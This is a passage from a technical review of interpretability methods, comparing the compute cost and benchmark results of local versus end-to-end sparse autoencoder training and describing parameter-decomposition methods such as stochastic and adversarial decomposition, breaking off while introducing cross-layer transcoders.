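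Training a local SAE requires running the language model only up to the chosen layer. Training an end-to-end SAE requires running the model to the end to get the original prediction, running it again with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and then propagating the gradient from the output back to the SAE. Several local SAEs can also train on the same set of activations, but each end-to-end SAE sends a different reconstruction into the later layers and so requires its own passes through them.

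End-to-end training is also done without shuffling (see the previous section). This adds no computation, but may make the SAE learn less from the same number of tokens.

Karvonen gives the example of six SAEs at a model's middle layer. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so two forward passes and one backward pass cost as much as four forward passes. Local collection stops halfway through the model, which saves a factor of two, and the six local SAEs share it, which saves a factor of six. The ratio is

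$$4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48$$

or 24 forward passes against half of one.

This is an upper limit, and careful code could use less compute. A backward pass normally takes as much compute as two forward passes because it computes gradients for both the weights and the activations. Here the language model's weights stay frozen, so training needs only the activation gradients, and only for the half of the model after the SAE. The forward pass with the reconstruction could also start at the SAE, since nothing changes in the earlier layers. If the six SAEs train side by side, they can share the original prediction. The total is then $1 + 6 \times (\tfrac12 + \tfrac12) = 7$ forward passes, or 14 times the compute of local training.

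End-to-end training raises total compute by a smaller factor than collection compute, because the SAE updates take the same amount either way. Suppose the updates take 10 units of compute and local collection takes 1. Local training then takes 11 units and end-to-end training takes $10 + 48 = 58$, about 5 times as much. If the updates take only 1 unit, the totals are 2 and 49, a ratio of almost 25. So the relative increase is largest for small SAEs on large models.

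Sharing activations creates a storage problem, because they take up far more space than text. According to *Llama Scope* (2024), a token in Llama-3.1-8B takes 2 bytes as text and about 8,000 bytes as an activation, so 500 million tokens would fill about 4 terabytes for a single layer. *Llama Scope* therefore trained its SAEs from a temporary buffer. The language model fills the buffer with activations, training draws from it in random order, and the model refills it when half are gone.

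Storage needs may be smaller than this suggests. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found that replaying a smaller set of activations cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss of quality. In the example above, that would leave 64 to 512 gigabytes. End-to-end training can't store and reuse its passes through the later layers, because the reconstruction they process changes as the SAE learns.

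### Measured training times

Braun and colleagues timed their runs on GPT2-small, using one NVIDIA A100 processor:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | Combined | End-to-end ÷ local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 12 h 30 min | 3.3 |
| 6 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 10 h 20 min | 1.9 |

The reported difference in training time between layer-local and end-to-end SAEs is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and Braun and colleagues gave a single figure of 2.5 in their October 2024 slides. The later-layer penalty in the combined SAE adds only minutes, because the two forward passes already produce the activations it compares.

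These ratios are far below 48 partly because Braun and colleagues trained one SAE at a time, so no work was shared between SAEs. Their SAEs were also large compared with the model, so updating them took up much of the time in every run. An SAE with 46,080 features and 768 dimensions has about 71 million weights, while GPT2-small has 124 million.

The local times allow a rough check of Karvonen's factors. The times rise by about 12 minutes per layer, presumably because the model has to run further before it reaches the SAE. On that basis, collection took about 70 minutes at layer 6 and everything else took about 3 hours 35 minutes. For a single SAE, Karvonen's factors make collection take eight times as long, which would bring the end-to-end run to about 12 hours 55 minutes, reasonably close to the measured 11 hours 20 minutes. Kaneko and colleagues' runs on GPT-2 Large took 8.4 hours against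 2.1, a ratio of four, which is also well below 48.

An SAE that is slower per token can still reach a given loss sooner. Chen and colleagues trained an end-to-end SAE on Gemma-2-2B that reached a cross-entropy of 2.60 after 37 hours, while their local SAE took 59 hours. But the end-to-end SAE needed 243 hours to reach 2.57.

As the previous section mentioned, neither a larger dictionary (76,800 features) nor twice the data noticeably helped local SAEs at layer 6. Training a local SAE on twice the data should take about nine and a half hours, so that run comes close to an equal-time comparison with end-to-end training. The local SAEs had also gained very little between 200,000 and 400,000 samples, which suggests that more training of the same kind would not have helped. But Braun and colleagues used the same ReLU architecture throughout, so their control doesn't rule out that a better local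 method could close the gap.

### Fine-tuning a local SAE

Because the combined SAE's features resembled the local SAE's, Braun and colleagues suggested saving time by starting from a local SAE. Karvonen tested a similar idea by training SAEs on MSE for the first 475 million of 500 million tokens, then on MSE plus KL divergence for the last 25 million. For comparison, Karvonen trained other SAEs on MSE plus KL throughout. Most of the tests used Gemma-2-2B, with 20, 40, 80 or 160 active features out of about 65,000. One configuration used Pythia-160M, with 80 active features out of about 16,000.

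The loss in the fine-tuning stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\big(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

Karvonen recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch because MSE and KL differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer. If the MSE is 0.4 and the KL divergence is 0.002, $\alpha$ is 200, which scales the KL term to 0.4. Half the sum of the two terms is then 0.4, the same as the MSE alone, so a sparsity penalty that worked in the MSE stage keeps its relative weight.

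For this to work, training has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise $\alpha\,\text{KL}$ would simply equal the MSE, and the KL divergence would have no effect. With $\alpha$ held constant, the gradient is almost exactly

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\text{MSE}\,\big(\nabla \ln \text{MSE} + \nabla \ln \text{KL}\big)$$

so a 1% reduction in KL counts as much as a 1% reduction in MSE, whatever their sizes. In practice the L0 of ReLU SAEs still drifted, so Karvonen added a rule that raised or lowered the sparsity penalty by 0.1% at a time to bring it back.

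The short fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the cross-entropy increase that remained after MSE training. On Pythia-160M it did slightly better than full end-to-end training, and on Gemma-2-2B it did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active features. The whole run, including the fine-tune, took about half as long as a full end-to-end run. Since only 5% of its training was end-to-end, a full end-to-end run must take about 2.1 times as long as a local one, which fits the range that Braun and colleagues measured.

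The saving could be larger, because Karvonen ran the language model through to its last layer even in the MSE stage. In the earlier example with totals of 11 and 58 units, using 5% of the tokens for end-to-end training would bring the total to about 13 units, a fifth more than local training and 77% less than full end-to-end training. Karvonen expects savings of over 90% in some common settings, such as larger models.

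With only 20 active features, the fine-tune did worse than full end-to-end training, and its loss was still falling when it stopped. Karvonen suggests that it needed more data or a different learning rate. An SAE with so few active features also has to be more selective about what it represents, and 25 million tokens may be too few to change that selection. With 160 active features, the fine-tune still improved results, even though MSE training alone already matched full end-to-end training. Karvonen did not tune the learning rate separately for the end-to-end runs, so they might do better with tuning.

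These results weaken one argument for full end-to-end training. Braun and colleagues argued that local SAEs waste much of their dictionary on features that don't matter to the output. If that were the main reason local SAEs raise cross-entropy, lowering it would probably require a largely new dictionary, which a short fine-tune is unlikely to produce. The argument may still hold for very sparse SAEs, or for the ReLU SAEs that Braun and colleagues studied.

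Google DeepMind has since used the method, though sparingly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a large open collection of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained their SAEs on local losses and then fine-tuned "a select few" end to end. Their loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}$$

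lets the user choose how much the KL term counts. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's version, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary MSE training.

### Adapting the language model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed the language model to suit a finished SAE. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

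$$\hat h(x) = W_0x + ABx$$

The rank of the update is the number of columns in $A$, so a low-rank update adds few parameters to train. The SAE also stayed frozen, and only the updates were trained to minimise the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE in place.

Training this way on 15 million tokens removed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy increase for Google's first Gemma Scope SAEs. The method worked better on larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. With an SAE the researchers trained themselves on Gemma-2-2B, the adapted model reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 in 12 hours, about 20 times faster than the end-to-end SAE. It needed about 130 times fewer backward passes through the model because it trained on 15 million tokens instead of 2 billion. On Llama-3.2-1B, the advantage shrank as the target cross-entropy got lower. Adaptation reached 2.73 in 9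 hours, compared with 96 hours for the end-to-end SAE, and 2.70 in 70 hours, compared with 156. Only the end-to-end SAE reached 2.67.

When Chen and colleagues inserted seven SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once, adaptation also helped, lowering the cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78.

Chen and colleagues found that training on KL divergence did not lead the model to reach similar outputs through different computations in later layers, a possibility that had worried Braun and colleagues. After adaptation, the activations following the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than before. The gains were uneven, however, and loss increased on 37% of tokens.

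A more basic problem is that the adapted model is no longer the one people wanted to explain. It performs about as well as the original on general tests, but it could compute some answers differently. Karvonen's fine-tune avoids this by changing only the SAE, and it preserved predictions slightly better than adapting every layer of the model. When Karvonen adapted only the layers after the SAE, the results were much worse than the fine-tune's.

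### Signs of a simple shared error

Karvonen tried several other small corrections. One added a low-rank linear map after the SAE, which changed the reconstruction $\hat a$ to $\hat a + UV\hat a$, and another added a small MLP. Each achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE, but adding either one to an already fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further gain.

Suppose an SAE raises cross-entropy by 0.10, fine-tuning removes 0.04 of that, and a linear map alone removes 0.024. If the two methods corrected unrelated errors, using both would remove about 0.064. Karvonen found that using both removed little more than fine-tuning alone, which suggests that they correct the same error.

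This is weaker evidence than it may seem. All these methods reduce the same KL divergence, which cannot fall below a certain limit when the number of active features is fixed. If fine-tuning comes close to that limit, any other correction could reduce the divergence only slightly further, however complicated the original error was.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the error is simple. Karvonen restricted the fine-tune to rank-2 updates of the SAE's own weights and still captured more than half of the gain. In an SAE of this size, a rank-2 update to one of the large weight matrices has about 0.1% as many free parameters as the full matrix. Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they adapted the language model instead. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

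Neither paper identifies the error. The theory section suggests that it may lie along the few directions that strongly affect the output, because MSE weights all directions equally. A low-rank update could correct the reconstruction along those directions without changing much else. The weight changes are compatible with this. In three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined, fine-tuning changed the decoder more than the encoder, so it altered the directions that features write more than the inputs that activate them.

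### Scores on SAEBench

A lower cross-entropy increase does not guarantee more useful features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 SAEs and found that the ones with the best reconstructions often did not score best on other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, learn a general set of features inside a more detailed one. They reconstructed slightly worse than some other designs but were better at separating concepts. Besides a version of cross-entropy increase, the benchmark contains seven tests:

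| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Predict a labelled concept, such as a text's language, from one feature or a few |
| RAVEL | Edit features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, and check that others, such as its language, stay the same |
| Feature absorption | Look for words where a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to activate because a more specific feature has replaced it |
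| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on data where gender and profession always go together, delete the gender features, and see how much better it identifies professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the features for one class and check that only that class becomes harder to detect |
| Unlearning | Suppress features linked to biology and check that the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest |
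| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then predict from the description which texts activate it |

Karvonen ran these tests on SAEs from the benchmark's collection after 15 million tokens of fine-tuning, and on the SAEs trained end to end from the start. The results were mixed, and some of the tests have since proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether scores stay stable across repeats of the same test, improve as an SAE trains, and agree with the true features of artificial data.

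| Test | Fine-tuned ReLU SAE | Fine-tuned TopK SAE | Full end-to-end SAE | Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | better | – | – | tracks the true features |
| RAVEL | better | worse | worse | low noise in its main score |
| Feature absorption | – | – | worse | not included |
| SCR | worse | better | worse | failed |
| TPP | worse | better | worse | failed |
| Unlearning | – | worse | – | not included |

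The first two columns of results compare each SAE with itself before fine-tuning, and the third compares end-to-end training with MSE training. A dash means Karvonen reports no clear change. The changes for TopK SAEs were small and inconsistent. When Karvonen trained TopK SAEs from scratch rather than taking them from the collection, fine-tuning slightly lowered SCR and TPP instead of raising them.

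Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP at all. On artificial data, an SAE with exactly the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted many features at once, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. Every SAE's TPP score fell during training when the test deleted 50 or more features. The low SCR and TPP scores of end-to-end SAEs are therefore poor evidence against them.

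RAVEL did better in the audit. Its main score varied by only 0.2% when Chanin repeated the test on one SAE, and it was one of the few measures that could distinguish very similar SAEs. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features, because it requires a real language model. Of the four tests on which the end-to-end SAEs did worse, only RAVEL has passed any of these checks, though Chanin did not audit one of the other three, feature absorption.

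The audit also suggests that adapting the model had little reliable effect on single-feature probing or automated interpretability. Chen and colleagues reported that adaptation raised the single-feature probing score from 0.732 to 0.760. This gain is smaller than the 0.035 difference that Chanin estimates is needed to distinguish two single runs of the test. The fall in automated interpretability, from 0.832 to 0.830, is also well within the noise. Chanin derived these limits from another SAE on the same model, so they are only a guide.

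### Unshuffled training data

Karvonen suspects that a lack of shuffling lowered the end-to-end SAEs' scores. In the runs from scratch, each update used only one passage of 1,024 tokens, and tokens from the same passage tend to share a subject and style. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that shuffling was important for SAEs on Pythia-2.8B with passages of 2,048 tokens. Earlier work on a tiny model with passages of 128 tokens had not found this, so shuffling may matter more when passages are long.

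Since the MSE-trained SAEs learned from the same unshuffled text, the missing shuffle would have to harm end-to-end training more than local training. This is plausible because MSE gives every direction the same weight in every passage, while the directions that matter to the output change with the input. An end-to-end update based on one passage may therefore favour the directions that matter in that passage.

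Karvonen compared batches of 2 and 32 passages during fine-tuning and found only minor differences. This suggests that correlated data does little harm during a short fine-tune. It is weaker evidence about training from scratch, because these SAEs had already learned their features from shuffled activations. Training end-to-end SAEs from the start with several batch sizes would be a better test, which Karvonen leaves to future work.

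### Worse features or a preference for tidy ones

The other explanation for the low scores is that the tests reward tidy features over an accurate description of a more entangled model. This is convincing for feature absorption. That test measures whether features track a word's first letter, which seldom affects what comes next in ordinary text. An end-to-end loss therefore puts little pressure on an SAE to represent the first letter cleanly, so a poor score may only show that the loss worked as intended. The poor score would still matter to someone who wanted to monitor everything a model represents.

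This argument is less convincing for RAVEL, which measures how the language model's own answers change after someone edits its features. If end-to-end SAEs were better at finding the variables the model uses, we might expect them to do better on this test. Their worse result could be partly explained by the model storing a city's country and language together, since no faithful set of features could then separate them. That can't be the full explanation, because Karvonen's MSE-trained SAEs separated them better in the same model, so at least some separation was possible.

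The poor agreement between SAEs trained from different random seeds on GPT2-small also counts against training SAEs on the output alone. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs were also trained with an MSE term, which may make them more stable, but Karvonen did not compare seeds.

To settle the question, researchers would need a model whose true features they know. Chanin's artificial data has known features but no later layers, so an end-to-end loss would have no output to preserve. The language model in *Sparse Transformer* has both, because its MLP outputs are sums of known vectors and it predicts real text. Training local and end-to-end SAEs on those outputs would show which kind learns features closer to the vectors the model uses.

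## Decomposing a model's weights by their effect on its output

SAEs and transcoders decompose activations, the results of a network's computation, whereas parameter decomposition splits up the weights that do the computing. It looks for parts that add up to the original weights, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. A part counts as needed if removing it would change the model's final output, so the objective is end-to-end.

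Because the parts must add up to the original weights, switching them all on always gives back the original network. An end-to-end SAE doesn't have this constraint, so it can send a value through a direction that the network never uses. But adding up correctly is a weak condition on its own, and each of the three methods below uses a stricter test than the one before it to check whether a part is needed.

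### Attribution-based decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method. Its example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps in weights scattered over several layers. Removing those weights should change the output on inputs that require this fact, but not on any others.

The method treats all the weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of parts $P_c$, each as long as $\theta$ itself. On each input $x$, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters:

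$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

Here $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs, and the term in brackets is a linear estimate of how much that output would change if part $c$ were removed. The method keeps the parts with the highest scores, runs the network with only those parts, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Two further losses make the parts sum to $\theta$ and push each part to have a low rank and occupy few layers.

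Braun and colleagues tested this on toy models whose correct parts they knew. In one that represents five features in two dimensions, the method found almost exactly the right directions (a cosine similarity of 0.998), but the parts were about 11% too small. In another, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, it found a part for each function.

In the second model, they also trained some hidden activations to match the original's, because the method might otherwise reach the same outputs through a different computation. But they did not want to match hidden activations everywhere, because theories of superposition predict that parts the network isn't using still add a little noise to them, which later nonlinearities filter out. Training for a perfect match would push the method to explain this noise too. They left how much to match as an open problem.

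Braun and colleagues also describe a way to cheat. Someone could train a separate network for each task the original can do, without looking inside the original, and use the weights of these networks as parts. One last part, equal to $\theta$ minus all the others, would make the parts sum to $\theta$. A single part would then reproduce the output on any input, but we would learn nothing from the parts about how the original works. To exclude such cases, they count a part as inactive only if it can be removed fully or partly, in any combination with other inactive parts, without changing the output. Nobody can check every combination, so they used the gradient scores as a proxy.

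### Learned importance and random ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give three reasons for replacing this method. Each part takes as much memory as the whole network. The user has to choose the number of active parts in advance, and the method works only for a narrow range of settings. It also relies on gradient attributions, which are often poor estimates of what an ablation would do.

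Inaccurate gradients were therefore a stated reason for the change, but there is little evidence that they caused the trouble. Both papers rely on earlier studies of attribution for this point, and the errors they diagnose in their own toy models mostly come from the number of active parts. In the model with 100 functions, for example, the first method split one matrix into 100 parts, while the second treats it as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the split to a badly chosen setting. The new method also changed all three things at once, so its better results don't show which change mattered most.

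The stochastic method splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, which are much smaller objects:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each part reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes to one direction, $U_c$. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A small trained network predicts an importance value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. Training then tests the prediction by weakening the parts at random:

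$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while a part with an importance of 0 can take any strength. If $g_c = 0.3$ and $r_c = 0.5$, the part runs at 65% strength. One loss compares the weakened network's output with the original's, and another penalises high importance values. Marking a part as unneeded lowers the penalty, but the part will then be weakened at random, which raises the output loss if the network did need it.

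Training still uses gradients to adjust the parts, but it measures the effect of an ablation by performing the ablation. For a companion loss, training weakens the parts of one matrix at a time and leaves the rest of the network intact. This loss measures error at the model's final output, so it isn't a local objective, even though Bushnaq and colleagues call it layerwise.

In the toy model with five features, the new parts were less than 1% too small. The method also worked on toy models that its predecessor had failed on, including one that spreads its functions over three layers.

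Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to transformers. They decomposed GPT2-small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf, and found 96 active parts. Suppressing parts specific to one athlete's name made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and hardly affected its prediction of the other athlete's sport.

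With so little text, most of the model's weights are unused, and the decomposition can write a new, smaller computation into them. Christensen and Smith made this harder by weakening only a random subset of layers at each step, so that no part could depend on the others being in a particular state.

### Adversarial ablation

Random ablation can miss combinations of parts whose removal does a lot of damage. For example, a model that answers yes or no might be undecided, with a "yes" logit of zero, while part A adds 3 to that logit and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit at zero, so a method that only removed all the unneeded parts together could mark both as unneeded.

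If both parts have an importance of zero, their strengths can vary independently and the logit becomes $3(m_A - m_B)$. Removing B alone raises the logit to 3, which moves the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.95, a KL divergence of 0.86. Giving only A an importance of 1 doesn't prevent this, since B can still be removed. Every permitted ablation leaves the answer unchanged only when both parts have an importance of 1. Importance therefore doesn't measure a part's net contribution, since both parts count as needed even though their effects on the answer cancel.

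Random strengths would give an average KL divergence of about 0.17 here, so random ablation would reveal the problem but underestimate it by a factor of five. With thousands of parts, the worst combinations are so rare that random sampling will almost never draw them. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model on random ablations alone and found permitted ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random.

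Their remedy was adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds a search for the most damaging permitted ablation. For a batch of $B$ texts, each $T$ tokens long, the output loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}(r) = \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} \text{KL}\big(f(x_b\mid W),\ f(x_b\mid W'(r))\big)$$

VPD uses this loss twice. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}}$ draws $r$ at random, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ adjusts $r$ by gradient ascent to maximize the loss, while keeping every value of $r$ between 0 and 1. Both usually weaken only a random subset of the weight matrices, which takes less compute than going through all 24 one by one.

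The minimality terms depend on how much each part is used. If $s_c = \sum_{b,t} |g_{b,t,c}|^p$ is the total use of part $c$ over the batch, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings $s_c$ closer to a plain count of the positions where the part has any importance. The second term discourages parts that do two unrelated jobs. If a part is needed at 512 positions, splitting it into two parts that are each needed at 256 leaves $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ unchanged but lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ by about 11%.

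The parts may not add up exactly to the original matrix. VPD treats the difference, $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_cV_c^\top$, as an extra part whose importance is always zero, so the model must work whether this part is on or off. A last term, $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$, is the mean squared size of these differences. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_\Delta$$

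The large weight on $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ looks odd, but the mean squared difference at the end of training was only about 0.0000024.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, decomposing every weight matrix except the embedding and unembedding. They started with 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use, and the average position in a text needed 205 of them.

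Many parts have an obvious role. One part of a key matrix, which helps determine the tokens the model attends to, matters mainly on the word "it", and another matters on newlines and the end-of-text marker.

How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which ones are on:

| Parts switched on | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
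| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each part at its importance value | 2.99 | 9% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. All rows except the first leave out $\Delta$. Keeping only the parts with some importance gives a worse result than also leaving the others on at random strength, so the supposedly unneeded parts together still do something useful.

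Bushnaq and colleagues could have improved the result in the row for importance above 0 by training on that test directly. They chose not to because a decomposition can score almost perfectly on it by cheating, as in the example with separately trained networks. Christensen and Smith had included a similar training term, with each part running at exactly its importance value, to help training converge.

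The match is much worse under adversarial ablation. Each step of the search adjusts the strengths of the unneeded parts to do more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Text generated under the 20-step ablations still wasn't entirely nonsensical. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160- and 320-step searches made the model confidently wrong.

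Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose 10,000 unneeded parts each shift a logit by 0.001, half up and half down. With all of them on, the shifts cancel. Setting their strengths at random typically moves the logit by about 0.03, but an adversary that removes every part with a negative shift moves it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues would still call such a decomposition valid, because the parts only contribute noise.

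This is why their evaluation restricts the adversary to the same strengths on all 128 texts in a batch. The noise should differ from text to text, while a real flaw in the decomposition should do harm on many texts at once. But this restriction also makes it hard to attribute the collapse at 160 steps to noise alone. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much more robustness is achievable, but don't know how much is enough.

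If unneeded parts are harmless in any combination, the explanations of two inputs can be merged, and the combined set of parts will still work on both. Someone who removes the parts that store certain knowledge can also expect the model to behave normally on inputs that don't need that knowledge. Ordinary editing is unlikely to produce the exact ablation that a 160-step search finds, so the decomposition may be good enough for that purpose, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants a guarantee.

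The ablation losses seem to prevent the feature splitting seen in large SAEs. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). If several narrow parts shared one job, they would interfere with each other whenever an ablation left the unneeded ones on.

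### Strong activity and importance

A part can be strongly active without being important. Bushnaq and colleagues define a part's activation as

$$a_c = \lVert U_c\rVert\; V_c^\top x$$

where $x$ is the input to the weight matrix. This measures how much the part writes at its own layer. Importance is about whether the final output depends on it.

A part should have an importance of 0 if it writes a large vector in a direction that later layers ignore, like $u$ in the small network of the first section, and an importance of 1 if it writes a much smaller vector in a direction that determines the answer.

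Superposition makes such mismatches common, because an input meant for one part also slightly activates others. A part's importance can also differ when its activation is the same. In Christensen and Smith's example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the word "bank" could activate a part equally both times, but the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager".

Judging importance therefore requires knowing what happens elsewhere in the text and in later layers. VPD's importance network uses the activations from all 24 matrices and can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its output is still a prediction, and small values seem to be mostly noise. In a test where a language model has to spot the odd one out among several text examples, VPD's parts did far better when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importance values below 0.1. Ignoring those values raised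 the decomposed model's cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95.

VPD no longer uses gradient attributions to decide which parts are active, but Bushnaq and colleagues still use them to trace how one part influences another. They warn that gradients can underestimate an effect that passes through a saturated attention head. A later section covers how often such estimates are wrong.

### Hidden activations without a local loss

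VPD trains on the output alone, so it could in principle have the same problem as the end-to-end SAEs from 2024, which preserved GPT2-small's predictions but made large errors in its later layers. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second version with an added loss on hidden activations. When unneeded parts were set to random strengths, the mean squared error in hidden activations was 0.33 with the added loss and 0.41 without it.

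Training directly on hidden activations removed only about a fifth of the error. This suggests that the rest of VPD's loss already keeps the hidden computation fairly close to the original, probably because VPD, unlike an end-to-end SAE, requires the parts to add up to the real weights and to work at many different strengths.

However, the test is mild because, on average, random strengths leave the unneeded parts half on. When every part ran at its importance value instead, the error in the main version was 0.85, about twice the error with random strengths. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider a perfect match desirable, since it would reproduce the noise from superposition. Braun and colleagues gave the same reason a year earlier.

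Christensen and Smith give an example of hidden differences that may be harmless. They decomposed a two-layer toy model that looks up which token followed an earlier one. The decomposition's output differed from the original's by a KL divergence of only 0.0001, but the first layer's attention pattern differed by 0.385. The correct answer requires just one position in that layer to attend to the right place, so most of the difference is probably at positions that don't affect the answer.

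Agreement between random seeds is less encouraging. The average best match between two runs of VPD was 0.52 for the directions that parts read and 0.48 for the directions they write. Both scores are well above the 0.13 for untrained parts, but only slightly above the 0.44 for transcoders trained end-to-end. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared whole rank-one matrices, the score was only 0.28. Tying the parts to the original weights therefore doesn't determine a unique decomposition, or at least not one that VPD finds reliably.

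### Cost and larger models

VPD takes a lot of compute for the size of model it has handled. The decomposition was trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the original model. Each step runs the original model once, the randomly weakened model once and the adversarially weakened model three times, with a backward pass for each of the weakened runs. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the original model. If training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, training this network alone took about twice as much compute as training the original model.

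The method also needs careful tuning, usually most of all for the weight of the importance penalty and the separate learning rates for the parts and the adversary. Deeper models may need more adversarial steps.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on single weight matrices in larger models, with poor results. In an odd-one-out test where random guessing scores 0.20, VPD's parts scored 0.37 on GPT2-small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Their own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. It pairs each weight part with an SAE-like feature that switches the part on, and trains on a local loss, the squared error at the matrix's output.

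The advantage of Cao and colleagues' method over VPD probably comes more from pairing parts with features than from its local loss. They argue that a signal from the final output is too remote to train parts deep inside a large model. If that were the main problem, adding the local loss to VPD should have closed much of the gap, but it raised VPD's scores only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24. VPD also needs tuning, so it is hard to tell whether it fails at this scale or only failed in these runs, which used 2 billion tokens.

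The two methods also have different aims. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's ablation losses after finding that they had mixed or negative effects. The parts their method finds are easier to interpret than VPD's, and removing selected parts from Qwen-3-8B affected the intended feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. But their training doesn't ensure that inactive parts can be safely removed in any combination.

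## Replacing every layer at once

VPD decomposes a whole model at once, while a transcoder usually covers a single MLP. To follow a computation from the prompt to the prediction, researchers replace every MLP with a transcoder and run the result as a replacement model.

Replacing every layer is much harder than replacing one MLP because, as the theory section explained, errors from earlier replacements distort the inputs to later ones. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier stayed close to its original performance when transcoders replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer at every position. Errors can build up even more in image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in a model that takes four denoising steps per image, and treats low error at each layer as insufficient evidence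 that the replacements work together.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The simplest replacement model uses one ordinary transcoder for each MLP. These are called per-layer transcoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder instead, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of the MLP there, the features $h^\ell$ and the reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$ are

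$$h^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_e^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_d^{k\to\ell} h^k$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The loss is

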